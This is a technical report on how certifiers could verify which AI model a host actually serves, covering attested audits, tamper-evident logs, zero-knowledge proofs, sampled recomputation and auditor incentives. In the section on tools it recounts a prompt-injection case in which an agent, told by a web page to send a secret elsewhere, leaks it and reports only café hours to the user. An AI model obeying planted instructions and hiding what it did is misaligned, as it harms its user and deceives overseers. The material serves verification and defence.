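Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed running the test itself in a TEE. The provider doesn't want to give the assessor its weights. The assessor doesn't want to give the provider its questions, because the provider could train the model to pass them. The procedure lets both keep their secrets:

1. A TEE starts from a published software image and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement of the image and the public key.
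2. The provider checks the statement and uploads its weights, encrypted so that only this TEE can read them.
3. The assessor uploads its test program and questions in the same way.
4. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed-off compartment that prevents the model or the test program from interfering with the measurements. The test produces one overall result.
5. The chip signs a statement linking the hash of the weights, the hash of the tests and the result. The TEE publishes this statement in a public log and shuts down.

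Another TEE then serves customers. It downloads the signed test result from the log, loads the provider's weights and hashes them. If the hash doesn't match the tested model's, the TEE shuts down. Otherwise, it sends each customer the answer with a signed statement that links the model's hash, the question, the answer and the test result. A customer who gets a harmful answer can show the statement to a regulator as evidence that the test missed something.

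This would fix the weakest entry on the parcel assistant's label, the language model's version. As an optional step, a TEE can also quantise a model and sign a statement that the smaller copy came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could have the smaller copy tested and then serve the full model, treating the test as a valid approximation. The two performed differently in the paper's experiment, so a label shouldn't rely on the smaller copy's test without evidence that they perform alike.

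### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, in Amazon's TEE. The TEE could not use a GPU, so the model ran on a CPU with its weights quantised to 4 bits. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with a 16-bit copy on an ordinary GPU.

| | 4-bit copy in the TEE | 16-bit copy on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
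| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The TEE itself probably didn't lower the scores. The 4-bit model got 52.6% and 48.6% of the multiple-choice questions right in two runs outside it, and with 500 questions, chance could easily produce differences of that size. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap between the two columns to the lower precision and a shorter limit on input length.

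According to the paper's results table, inference with the TEE cost about 48 times as much as inference on a GPU. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times, but in the table that ratio is for an ordinary processor without a TEE, which cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens.

Even this would be affordable for occasional tests. If the laboratory's 1,000 attempts to trick the parcel assistant into a refund took 500 tokens each, the run would cost $29 instead of 60 cents and take about three days on one machine instead of 41 minutes. But the customers' answers also have to come from a TEE, and 200,000 conversations of the same length would cost $5,800 a month instead of $120. Each answer would also appear more slowly than most people read.

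Schnabl and colleagues expected that secure GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a later system that ran Llama-3 8B on an NVIDIA H100 GPU with its security protections switched on. The system's own checks and encryption added a single-digit percentage to the GPU's computing time for each request. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues also used a protected H100, and found that logging every disclosure of user data made an AI agent's tasks take 0.44% longer. Neither figure includes the overhead of the secure hardware itself, so they can't replace the 21.7. They do suggest that the additional software adds little time once the model can run on a GPU.

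### Linking a hidden program to its audit results

Imamura covers secret software in general and assumes that the developer may present forged, outdated or mismatched certificates. The scheme uses two tools, a builder and an auditor, each running in a TEE. The builder turns the developer's secret source code into a program, and the chip signs a statement linking the hashes of the two. The auditor examines the same source code, and the chip signs a statement linking the code's hash to the audit's verdicts.

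An ordinary attestation gives the buyer the hash of the running program. The builder's statement links that hash to a source-code hash, and the auditor's statement links the source-code hash to the verdicts. If the developer combines an audit of one program with a build of another, the source-code hashes differ and the check fails. The buyer never sees the code, but the builder and auditor must both be public tools. Otherwise, the buyer would be trusting their makers instead of the developer.

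A language model doesn't need the builder, because its weights file can be hashed directly. The auditor runs a benchmark on a secure GPU, and the chip signs the score together with the hash of the weights. One certificate can cover any number of servers that load the same file. Imamura's prototype only ran a standard security scanner on Python code, so the experiment by Schnabl and colleagues is still the better evidence that the method works for language models.

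Imamura makes the audit's settings public, so buyers can see exactly what the auditor looked for. Schnabl and colleagues keep the questions secret so that the provider can't train on them, but customers see only a hash of the test and have to trust the assessor that it was serious. A label could include a description of the test and some sample questions, while the rest of the test stays secret.

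Imamura warns that a developer may run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. A certificate means that "this audit, under this configuration, produced these results", but other audits may have failed. Imamura proposes that buyers specify in advance which audits they require.

That stops a provider from choosing an easy test, but the provider can still repeat the required test until the model passes by luck. In the scheme by Schnabl and colleagues, the TEE publishes the result automatically, which helps. But a TEE doesn't guarantee that the machine stays on, so a host who expects a bad result could shut it down before the TEE publishes. To prevent this, the assessor could withhold the test questions until the start of a run is in the log, and count any run without a result as a failure.

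### How a public log can fail

The log is meant to be append-only, so its operator can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones. A short summary value for the whole log depends on every entry's hash, so changing an old entry changes the summary, and anyone who kept the earlier summary can detect the change. A log of tested models would give buyers a dated history of versions and results, including failures.

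Shiina and colleagues describe two ways that an operator can still cheat. In a "split view", the operator shows different logs to different readers. The assessor might see an entry withdrawing a model's certificate while customers see a log without it. In a "rollback", the operator presents a copy of the log from before the withdrawal. Readers can catch both by comparing the logs they see, or independent witnesses can monitor the log.

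Running the log in a TEE is another defence, but it is not enough alone, because a provider could run two logs with identical, approved software and record unwelcome entries in only one. Shiina and colleagues therefore give each log its own cryptographic key and tie the AI service to one log, so users can check that they are reading the right one. In a certification scheme, the assessor could keep its own copy of the log and publish the summary value daily.

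### What existing services prove

Most services that use TEEs for AI were designed to protect customers' data. Apple's system, for example, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, and Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* presents it as a way to extend those devices' privacy to the cloud. In a text quoted on the German technology site ComputerBase, Apple promises to publish measurements of all the code running on the system in a tamper-proof log. Users' devices will send data only to machines that can attest to running listed software. This automatic check is a major strength because very few people would check a hash themselves. But the commitment covers code and privacy, and a listed release can still contain a model that gives poor answers.

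Microsoft's confidential inferencing service comes closer to what a label requires. According to Bicakci, it runs a language model in a confidential virtual machine and has a publicly verifiable policy specifying which versions of the model, the server software and the system prompt are approved. This ties the service to approved model versions as well as protecting data. However, Microsoft chooses which versions to approve, and its approval does not mean that an independent laboratory has tested them.

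*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, sets out design principles and security risks. Anthropic's announcement of the proposal, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, describes tools for showing that only servers proven trustworthy can read encrypted data. The aims are to protect users' data and prevent theft of the weights. Showing customers which version of Claude answered them is not a stated aim, although the same hardware could be used for it.

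Newer services also focus on protecting users' data rather than on showing which model users get. In September 2026, the Canadian company Cohere launched an encrypted version of its hosting service that is meant to keep customers' data secret even from Cohere. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to make all the serving software open source so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't leak data. Auditors could use the same code to check how the software measures the weights. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for risks across several interactions while remaining compatible with the company's promise not to retain customers' data.

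The focus on privacy affects whom these systems guard against. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists "a malicious guest image supplied by the model provider" among the threats its technology does not protect against. This suits model providers, who worry about the company running the data centre. But a label needs to protect buyers from the model provider, so the provider can't be the only one to approve the server software and supply the reference values.

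*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms for governing deployed AI systems, based mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026. None of the four companies offered attestation through its AI interface. Ansari expects attestation to take two to three years to arrive, and attributes the delay to the companies' product decisions rather than missing technology. Ansari estimates that providing a signed certificate for every answer would need five to ten years of research. None of the companies cryptographically signs its evaluation results, and Ansari thinks this also needs research.

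These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. Ansari also excluded Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service because it largely repeats OpenAI's, and so may have missed the most relevant evidence. The estimate of five to ten years seems too long for certificates on individual answers, because Schnabl and colleagues already included them in their 2025 design and ran its prototype on a real language model. The harder tasks are to make certificates work for the largest models and to persuade companies to offer them.

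### An update, step by step

Suppose the parcel assistant's host adopts the scheme by Schnabl and colleagues. The laboratory's test program contains the approved system prompt and a stand-in for the payment system, and it counts how often the model approves an improper refund. In October, the model with hash A approved none in 1,000 attempts, and the log contains that result. In December, the host wants to switch to a new version:

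1. The host loads the new weights into the TEE that serves customers. Their hash is B.
2. The TEE compares B with the tested hash, A. They don't match, so it shuts down. The host puts the old version back in service.
3. The host uploads the new weights to a testing TEE, and the laboratory uploads its refund test, now with some new tricks.
4. The new model approves four improper refunds. The chip signs the result, and the TEE adds it to the log.
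5. The host trains the model further, which produces hash C. This version approves none in 1,000 attempts, and the log gets another entry.
6. The host loads version C into the serving TEE along with its test result. The hashes match, and the laboratory issues a label with a new date.

The hash check in step 2 fails after any change to the weights, however harmless, so the scheme still needs a rule for how much retesting each kind of update requires. The check also can't stop the host from running version B on an ordinary server that provides no attestation. The system receiving the answers therefore has to refuse any that arrive without a valid attestation. Apple's devices do this for their users, and the software company's server could do it for the courier's customers.

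Tests that need human judgement, such as the questions on refund rules, don't fit the scheme as well because a person can't grade answers inside a TEE. The laboratory could run an AI judge there instead, but the chip would sign the judge's verdicts even when they were wrong. Or the TEE could send the encrypted answers to the laboratory, where a person would grade them and sign the final verdict.

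Version A passed in October, so the host could go back to it in March even if fraudsters had found a new trick in January. To prevent this, the laboratory would need to add a withdrawal to the log, and the serving TEE would need to check the latest entries each time it starts. A hardware security flaw can also end a certificate. Imamura notes that when a chip maker revokes a compromised firmware version, results signed under it are no longer valid and the test must be rerun, even if the model is unchanged.

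### Prompts, routing and tools

Attestation can also cover some parts of a hosted product that a hash of the weights leaves out. Bicakci's design for scoring grant applications also measures the prompt template and the scoring rubric, and *Trusted Model Environment* includes the system prompt in the signed statement for each answer. But every routine edit to the prompt then needs a new reference value.

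In the parcel example, the software company adds its own system prompt before the request reaches the host. The host's attestation can show which text the model received, but not whether the laboratory approved it. The software company would also need to run its part of the product in a TEE, or show the laboratory the signed statements so the laboratory could compare the prompts.

Routing determines which server receives a request before the request reaches any TEE. An attestation from one server is not evidence about another, so the customer's software has to check the server it is connected to. Even that check may not be enough. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research showing that an attacker can redirect a supposedly verified connection to a compromised machine, a weakness that affected Meta's private AI processing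 for WhatsApp.

Attestation can also succeed while the service gets worse. The servers involved in Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 had a configuration that would probably have been on the approved list, so every attestation would have been valid.

Tools are harder to cover because they act outside the protected area. Shiina and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that had been given a secret and told not to share it. When the user later asked for a café's opening hours, the agent fetched a web page that contained an instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent sent it and told the user only the opening hours. A hash check would not have caught the leak because no file had changed. In Shiina and colleagues' system, the software must log the contents, recipient and reason for each outgoing message before sending it, so the user can at least find out afterwards.

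The parcel assistant has a similar gap, because someone could raise the refund limit from €50 to €500 in the courier's payment system without changing the weights or the prompt. The label should therefore name the tools that the attestation doesn't cover, and the laboratory should check their settings separately.

### Chip makers, physical access and very large models

Attestation replaces trust in the host with trust in the chip maker. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists three requirements: the maker's root keys must be safe, its firmware must be sound, and the chip must not leak secrets through side channels such as timing. Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on hardware from Amazon, which also runs the cloud and sells access to AI models. They suggest repeating a test on several makers' hardware, so that each buyer can rely on the maker it trusts. But this increases the risk of theft,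 because a flaw in any one of the chips could expose the weights and the test questions.

Physical access is a more serious problem. Imamura cites research showing that someone with access to the machine can extract the keys that sign attestations, using equipment that costs less than $1,000, and then forge attestations. NVIDIA explicitly excludes physical attacks from its technology's protections, and Cohere's *Security Model* excludes those requiring deep physical access to the hardware. These exclusions are reasonable when the concern is a dishonest employee or a hacker on the network, but they leave a much bigger gap for a label if the company being checked owns the data centre.

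Imamura recommends running audits on machines that belong to a third party with no stake in the result, such as a cloud company. This is practical for a test that takes a few hours, but far less so for serving millions of customers, since a developer with its own data centres would have to move its service onto someone else's machines. Ansari rates attestation as only partly effective against a state-level operator, which might be able to compromise the chip maker's keys.

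Most providers are not that determined, though. A host that quantises a model to save money can simply not mention it, whereas forging a chip's signature takes planning, expertise and a willingness to commit fraud. Attestation would therefore still prevent the kinds of undisclosed change that are most likely to happen.

The largest models are harder to attest because they don't fit on one chip. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that secure GPUs did not yet work together in groups. Every chip that holds part of the weights needs to be attested, and the connections between chips need protection. If one of a model's 16 chips is outside the protected area, whoever controls that chip may be able to change the model's answers. Ansari adds that the problem is greater when a network splits one request among machines with different owners.

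Some chips may not support this kind of attestation. According to *FlashProve-Next*, it works only on particular GPUs, and not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, both of which Anthropic uses alongside NVIDIA's GPUs. If a provider sends some requests to attested GPUs and others to TPUs, the assessor can base a label on hardware evidence only for the first group. For the others, the assessor needs a method that doesn't depend on the chip, such as a zero-knowledge proof or recomputing a sample of the answers.

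## Cryptographic proofs and recomputed samples

A provider can also prove cryptographically that an answer came from a particular model. Such a proof does not depend on a chip maker's signature, so in principle it works for models on any hardware. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret. Proving an answer still takes much more computation than producing it, but an assessor can learn a lot from checking a random sample of answers.

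### From commitment to verification

Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, describes a procedure that an outside auditor could follow:

1. **Commitment.** The provider computes a short value from the weights and publishes it. Like a hash, this value ties the provider to one set of weights.
2. **Computation.** The auditor sends a question. The provider runs the model and keeps the intermediate results.
3. **Proof.** The provider computes a proof that the answer follows from the question and the committed weights.
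4. **Verification.** The auditor checks the proof against the question, the answer and the published commitment, without needing the weights.

With this method, as with any hosted model, the provider sees the laboratory's test questions. The laboratory could hide them from the provider by running the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE) instead.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model multiplies its input by one secret weight and adds another. The weights are 3 and 4, so an input of 2 gives 3 × 2 + 4 = 10.

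The provider can commit to these weights with a standard method called a Pedersen commitment. It picks a random number, called a mask, for each weight. It then calculates 2^weight × 3^mask and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. With masks of 3 and 2, the calculations are:

- first weight: 2³ × 3³ = 216, which leaves a remainder of 9
- second weight: 2⁴ × 3² = 144, which leaves a remainder of 6.

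The provider publishes 9 and 6. When the auditor sends the input 2, the provider returns the answer, 10, and a combined mask, which it calculates from the masks in the same way as the answer: 3 × 2 + 2 = 8. The auditor then compares two remainders:

- from the published commitments: 9² × 6 = 486, which leaves 3
- from the answer and the combined mask: 2¹⁰ × 3⁸ = 6,718,464, which also leaves 3.

The remainders match, so the auditor accepts the answer. If the provider had secretly used 2 as the first weight, the answer would have been 8. With the same mask, the second remainder would have been 18, and the check would have failed. A dishonest provider could defeat the check in this small example by trying every possible mask, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

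The auditor learns that the committed weights turn 2 into 10. Six pairs of whole numbers do that, from 0 and 10 to 5 and 0, and the commitments don't narrow them down because every possible weight has a mask that fits it. But if the auditor also tries the input 1 and gets 7, subtraction reveals both weights. Any customer could work this out from the answers alone, and a zero-knowledge proof can't prevent that. Each answer from a model with billions of weights reveals far less about them, though competitors can still imitate the model through distillation.

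The auditor doesn't learn whether 3 and 4 are good weights. Like a hardware attestation, a proof shows only that the committed model is the one that ran, so someone still has to test whether that model is safe.

### From two weights to billions

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains two techniques that extend this idea to language models. A model mostly multiplies numbers and adds up the results. The sumcheck protocol lets a provider prove such a total without the verifier adding up the terms. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 short rounds. In each round, the provider sends a formula that summarises the remaining terms. The verifier checks that it matches the previous claim, then picks a random number to put into it. A false formula gives the same result as the true one for only a few numbers, so a provider that starts with a false total will almost certainly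 end with a false claim about the committed data.

Other steps, such as exponentials, are hard to express as sums. For these, the provider uses a lookup, a proof that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

The proof has to account for every intermediate value, which can take up far more memory than the model itself. It also uses a kind of whole-number arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for.

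### What a proof costs

*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for zkGPT, a proof system for the small language model GPT-2, on a machine with 192 processor cores. Proving 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as the 94.55 milliseconds it took to generate the response. Using more than 16 threads didn't speed up the proof, because the extra threads mostly waited for data from memory.

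Their own system, zkComposer, divides the computation into parts and proves them in parallel. Neighbouring parts share a commitment to the values that pass between them, so the provider can't finish one part with one set of values and start the next with another. This made proving GPT-2 up to 6.84 times faster. If the full gain applied to the 64-token example, the proof would take about 22 seconds, still some 230 times as long as the response took. Proving the parts one after another instead cut peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1, but loses the speed gained by working in parallel.

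Xia and colleagues timed six proof systems and found that no single step dominates in all of them. When zkLLM ran a model with 7 billion weights on 1,024 tokens, the slowest step was "opening" commitments (proving that particular values match them), which took 36% of the time. At 2,048 tokens, recalculating the model's intermediate values in the form required for the proof took 44%.

Another system, for fine-tuning, took about 11.5 seconds to open the commitments to the weights, regardless of input length. Opening the commitments to the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds with 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds with 2,048. Providers that want faster proofs of long conversations therefore need to reduce the work on intermediate values. Memory can also be a limit, as one fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-weight model needed 45 GB, too much for a 40 GB GPU.

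The newest systems are much faster. The table combines the zkGPT measurement, figures that Xia and colleagues collected (including one from a blog post by the company Attestable), and figures from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. The systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things, so their speeds are only roughly comparable.

| Proof system | Model and number of weights | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
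|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 0.12 billion | 192-core CPU machine | 0.4 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 0.27 billion | CPU server | 1.4 |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One A100 GPU | 2.6 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 53 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | One H100 GPU | 111 |

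A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. At that rate, proving all of the parcel assistant's 200,000 monthly conversations, at 500 tokens each, would cost about $1,560. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Proving every conversation would produce that many in three days. Sable is therefore better suited to models whose weights are already public.

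FlashProve, from Anthropic, hides the weights. According to Solberg, its standard proof covers only one token, the one most likely to follow a given text. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but by a looser criterion, and neither setting checks the random choice of words that most chatbots use. Solberg's own system competes with FlashProve, but Solberg also credits FlashProve with smaller proofs and a machine-checked security argument. *FlashProve-Next* reports checking an 8 MiB proof file in 10.1 milliseconds, though for a tiny reference computation rather than a language model.

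These results mean that size alone no longer prevents cryptographic proofs of a large model's answers. The remaining difficulties are the computation needed to prove every answer and ensuring that the proof covers the same model the assessor tested.

### Which model the proof covers

Sable and FlashProve both replace a model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes some of its answers. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

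Those scores are reassuring, but a laboratory should treat the whole-number version as a separate model. If the laboratory tests the original and the host then proves answers from the whole-number version, the test results on the label are for a different model from the one the proofs cover. The host also has to serve the whole-number version to customers, not just run it to produce proofs.

The software that checks proofs can be faulty too. Xia and colleagues found that a reworked public version of zkLLM accepted proofs after someone changed the weights, because the code did not tie their values to the claim. An assessor would have received a valid-looking proof for the wrong model. Before relying on a proof program, a certifier should test whether it accepts proofs made with altered weights.

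A provider can also choose weights that make most of a large model's calculations trivial. Xia and colleagues therefore warn that a valid proof does not show that a large model did the work. Such a proof could mislead a buyer who pays for a large model, but this matters less for a label based on tests of the committed weights, because a trivial model that passes demanding tests has still met the requirements.

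### Checking a random path

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking only a few parts of each computation. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron uses the weights to combine numbers from the previous layer into a new number, called an activation.

The provider commits to the weights in advance and to all the activations when it answers a question. The verifier then picks a random output neuron. The provider reveals that neuron's activation, the numbers that went into it and the relevant weights, and the verifier repeats the calculation. Next, the verifier picks one of the neurons that supplied those numbers, checks it in the same way, and continues back through the layers to the question.

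Checking a complete path from the question to the answer would work better than checking isolated neurons, because two models often differ noticeably only in their later layers. A check in an early layer could pass even when the answer came from the wrong model.

For Llama-2-7B, the provider needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations, and the verifier needed 12.44 milliseconds to check a path. On the same computer, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to verify it. The faster method sends about 3.4 MB of data per check, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM.

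The method's guarantee is also weaker. It aims to detect a provider that runs a substantially different model and honestly reports that model's activations. In the experiment on language models, it distinguished the chat version of Llama-2-7B from the version without chat training on 25 short texts. That experiment did not include a quantised copy of the same model, the substitute a host would be most tempted to use.

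Instead of swapping models, a provider could falsify a single neuron. In a layer of 4,096, a random path has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that neuron, so the verifier would need to check about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of finding it. Several attempts to forge a convincing set of activations failed, but Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist and that full protection for language models is still an open problem.

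The method also reveals the weights used along each path, so repeated checks would gradually expose a closed model. A developer might accept this if the assessor works on its premises and keeps the data confidential, but it can't offer the check to every customer.

### Recomputing recorded blocks

An assessor can instead have someone repeat part of the computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AFTUNE, a system that does this for both ordinary answers and fine-tuning.

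AFTUNE divides the model into blocks of neighbouring layers and, during fine-tuning, also groups the training steps. The provider saves the values that enter and leave each block and immediately sends the client their hashes. Later, the client chooses some blocks, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) recomputes them from the saved inputs. The TEE needs to hold only one block at a time, so it can check a model too large to fit inside it. The client never sees the weights but must trust the TEE's maker.

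AFTUNE made fine-tuning take 11–36% longer for language models with 8 and 14 billion weights, and the provider had to store 131–304 GB for every 2,048 training examples. Larger blocks reduce both the added time and the storage, but each check takes longer and there are fewer blocks to sample.

Suppose the parcel assistant's label allows the host to fine-tune the model every month, using only training data that the laboratory has approved. AFTUNE would let the laboratory check whether the host complied. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of blocks would have a 99.3% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the training steps. Small changes are harder to find. With one of the tested block sizes, checking half the blocks would have only a 50% chance of catching a provider that altered 10% of the weights in a single step. Even if every check passes, the laboratory needs to test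 the new model, because approved training can have bad results.

The client must choose the blocks after the provider has sent the hashes. Otherwise the provider could compute the selected blocks correctly and cheat on the rest.

### Why honest computers disagree

Computers usually round numbers as they calculate, so the order of calculations can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4, and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

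Different chips may add the same numbers in different orders, and so may a single chip when it handles a different number of requests at once. This can produce slightly different results, which can change the word a model chooses and affect every word after it. An assessor who repeats a request and gets a different answer therefore can't conclude that the provider cheated.

AFTUNE deals with this by comparing the values inside the model and accepting small differences. But a provider might hide a deliberate change within the accepted range. Jin and colleagues found that checking answers in a common 16-bit number format produced rounding errors that were often as large as the smallest changes needed to alter the output, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. The errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller with 32-bit numbers, which Jin and colleagues recommend as the minimum for checking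 answers.

They add that an attack would be difficult in practice because the provider would have to work out the right change while the customer waited. This is probably enough protection against a host that only wants to save money. But storing weights in 32 bits takes twice as much memory as in 16, and a host that already quantises its model to 4 bits is unlikely to accept the increase.

Whole-number arithmetic is a neater solution. Whole numbers that need no rounding add up to the same total in any order. If all other rounding steps in the model are also fixed, as they are in Sable's, two computers that run it faithfully will produce exactly the same output, and the assessor can treat any difference as a fault.

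### How many answers to check

If a host secretly uses another model for 1% of answers, and each check reliably detects this, an assessor who checks 299 randomly chosen answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one substituted answer. The arithmetic is the same as for the hiring tool.

If a check recognises only some substitutions, or the host substitutes fewer answers, the assessor needs a larger sample:

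| Share of answers from another model | Chance that a check recognises one | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |
| 0.03% | 100% | 9,985 |

The last row matches the share of traffic that Anthropic expected its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 to affect. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find something that rare, and an assessor who suspects that a particular subject is affected would do better to concentrate on questions about it.

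The number of checks doesn't depend on how many answers the host produces, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. A host with 200 million conversations a month needs no more checks than one with 200,000. At Sable's price, 299 proofs of the parcel assistant's conversations would cost less than $20.

Xia and colleagues call the general approach "commit first, prove later". For the parcel assistant, it could work like this:

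1. The host publishes a commitment to the model that the laboratory tested.
2. With every answer, the host sends the software company a receipt. This contains a hash of the full input, including the system prompt, and a hash of the answer.
3. The software company rejects any answer without a receipt and gives the laboratory a list of all the receipts.
4. At the end of each month, the laboratory picks 299 receipts at random.
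5. For each one, the host has to supply a proof or let the laboratory recompute the answer. The laboratory counts missing evidence as a failure.

The host doesn't know which answers the laboratory will choose, so it can't recognise a test and treat it differently. The laboratory can also check for short-lived faults after they have ended. Grok's 16 hours of antisemitic posts in July 2025 would make up about 2.2% of a month. If the answers were spread evenly over the month, a sample of 299 answers would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one from those hours. The laboratory could then compare that answer's input with the approved system prompt.

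The main difficulty is privacy, because the laboratory may have to see real customers' questions. The software company could ask customers for permission or remove their details first, but removing details would change the hash in the receipt. A zero-knowledge proof could hide the questions, but the laboratory would then have to rely on the proof to show that the input contained the right system prompt.

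### What a certifier could use today

For small models, a certifier can ask for a proof of each important decision. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports using a single server to produce proofs for every model in a standard set of AI programs for small devices. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens on 32 processor threads took 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds for a larger version. That is too slow for a chat, but a hiring tool built on a small model could spend several minutes on each application without much trouble. Wang likewise recommends minutes-long proofs for medical and legal decisions, audits and checks by regulators.

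For larger models, the most practical use is proving the result of a single test. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a committed model achieves a claimed score on text chosen by the auditor. For a 512-token test, proving the main operations took 15.7 seconds with the smallest model (125 million weights) and 130.6 seconds with a model of 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes longer, but the provider does it only once per version.

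The laboratory could use the same approach for its 1,000 attempts to trick the parcel assistant into a refund. The test result and later answers would then refer to the same commitment, so the laboratory could check that customers were still getting the model that passed. At Sable's speed, one GPU could prove all 500,000 tokens in a little over three hours, for about $8. The 1,000 proofs are far fewer than the 20,000 that would leak the weights, but a host with a closed model should still ask the laboratory to keep the proofs confidential.

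For large hosted models, certifiers should check a sample of answers rather than ask for a proof of every one. The host has to cooperate by publishing a commitment and issuing receipts. A certifier could start with hosts of open-weight models, because it can recompute those models' answers on its own machines without a trusted execution environment (TEE) or access to any secrets.

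## Who pays the assessor, and who checks after the label is issued

Proofs and random samples help only if the assessor is willing to report a bad result. The company that wants a label usually chooses and pays the assessor, and it can hire a different one next year. Customers, job applicants and regulators rely on the result but have no say in who does the work. An assessor may lose a client by failing it and put off others, but loses nothing by wrongly passing it unless someone finds out. Even without a bribe, an assessor can help a client pass by choosing gentler tests or giving it the benefit of the doubt.

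### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The rules already included safeguards that reformers often propose. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and the average fee of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) was less than the cost of taking the required readings at most plants.

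Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
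- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant or the auditor.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges' own readings put 59% over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from better auditors. Plants under the new system also polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties.

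The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen. The new system also did little about plants that avoided auditing. About three in ten submitted no report in a typical year, with no significant difference between the two groups. According to 3ie, which supported the research, Gujarat's regulator changed its rules in response to the findings to make audits independent.

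### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal in a sample of about half a million popular sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up for e-mails and installed downloads to find sites that sent junk mail or spyware. By this measure, 50 of the 924 sites with the seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

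A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site less if it had the seal. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Untrustworthy sites sought the seal more than others did, and TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. TRUSTe had withdrawn only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

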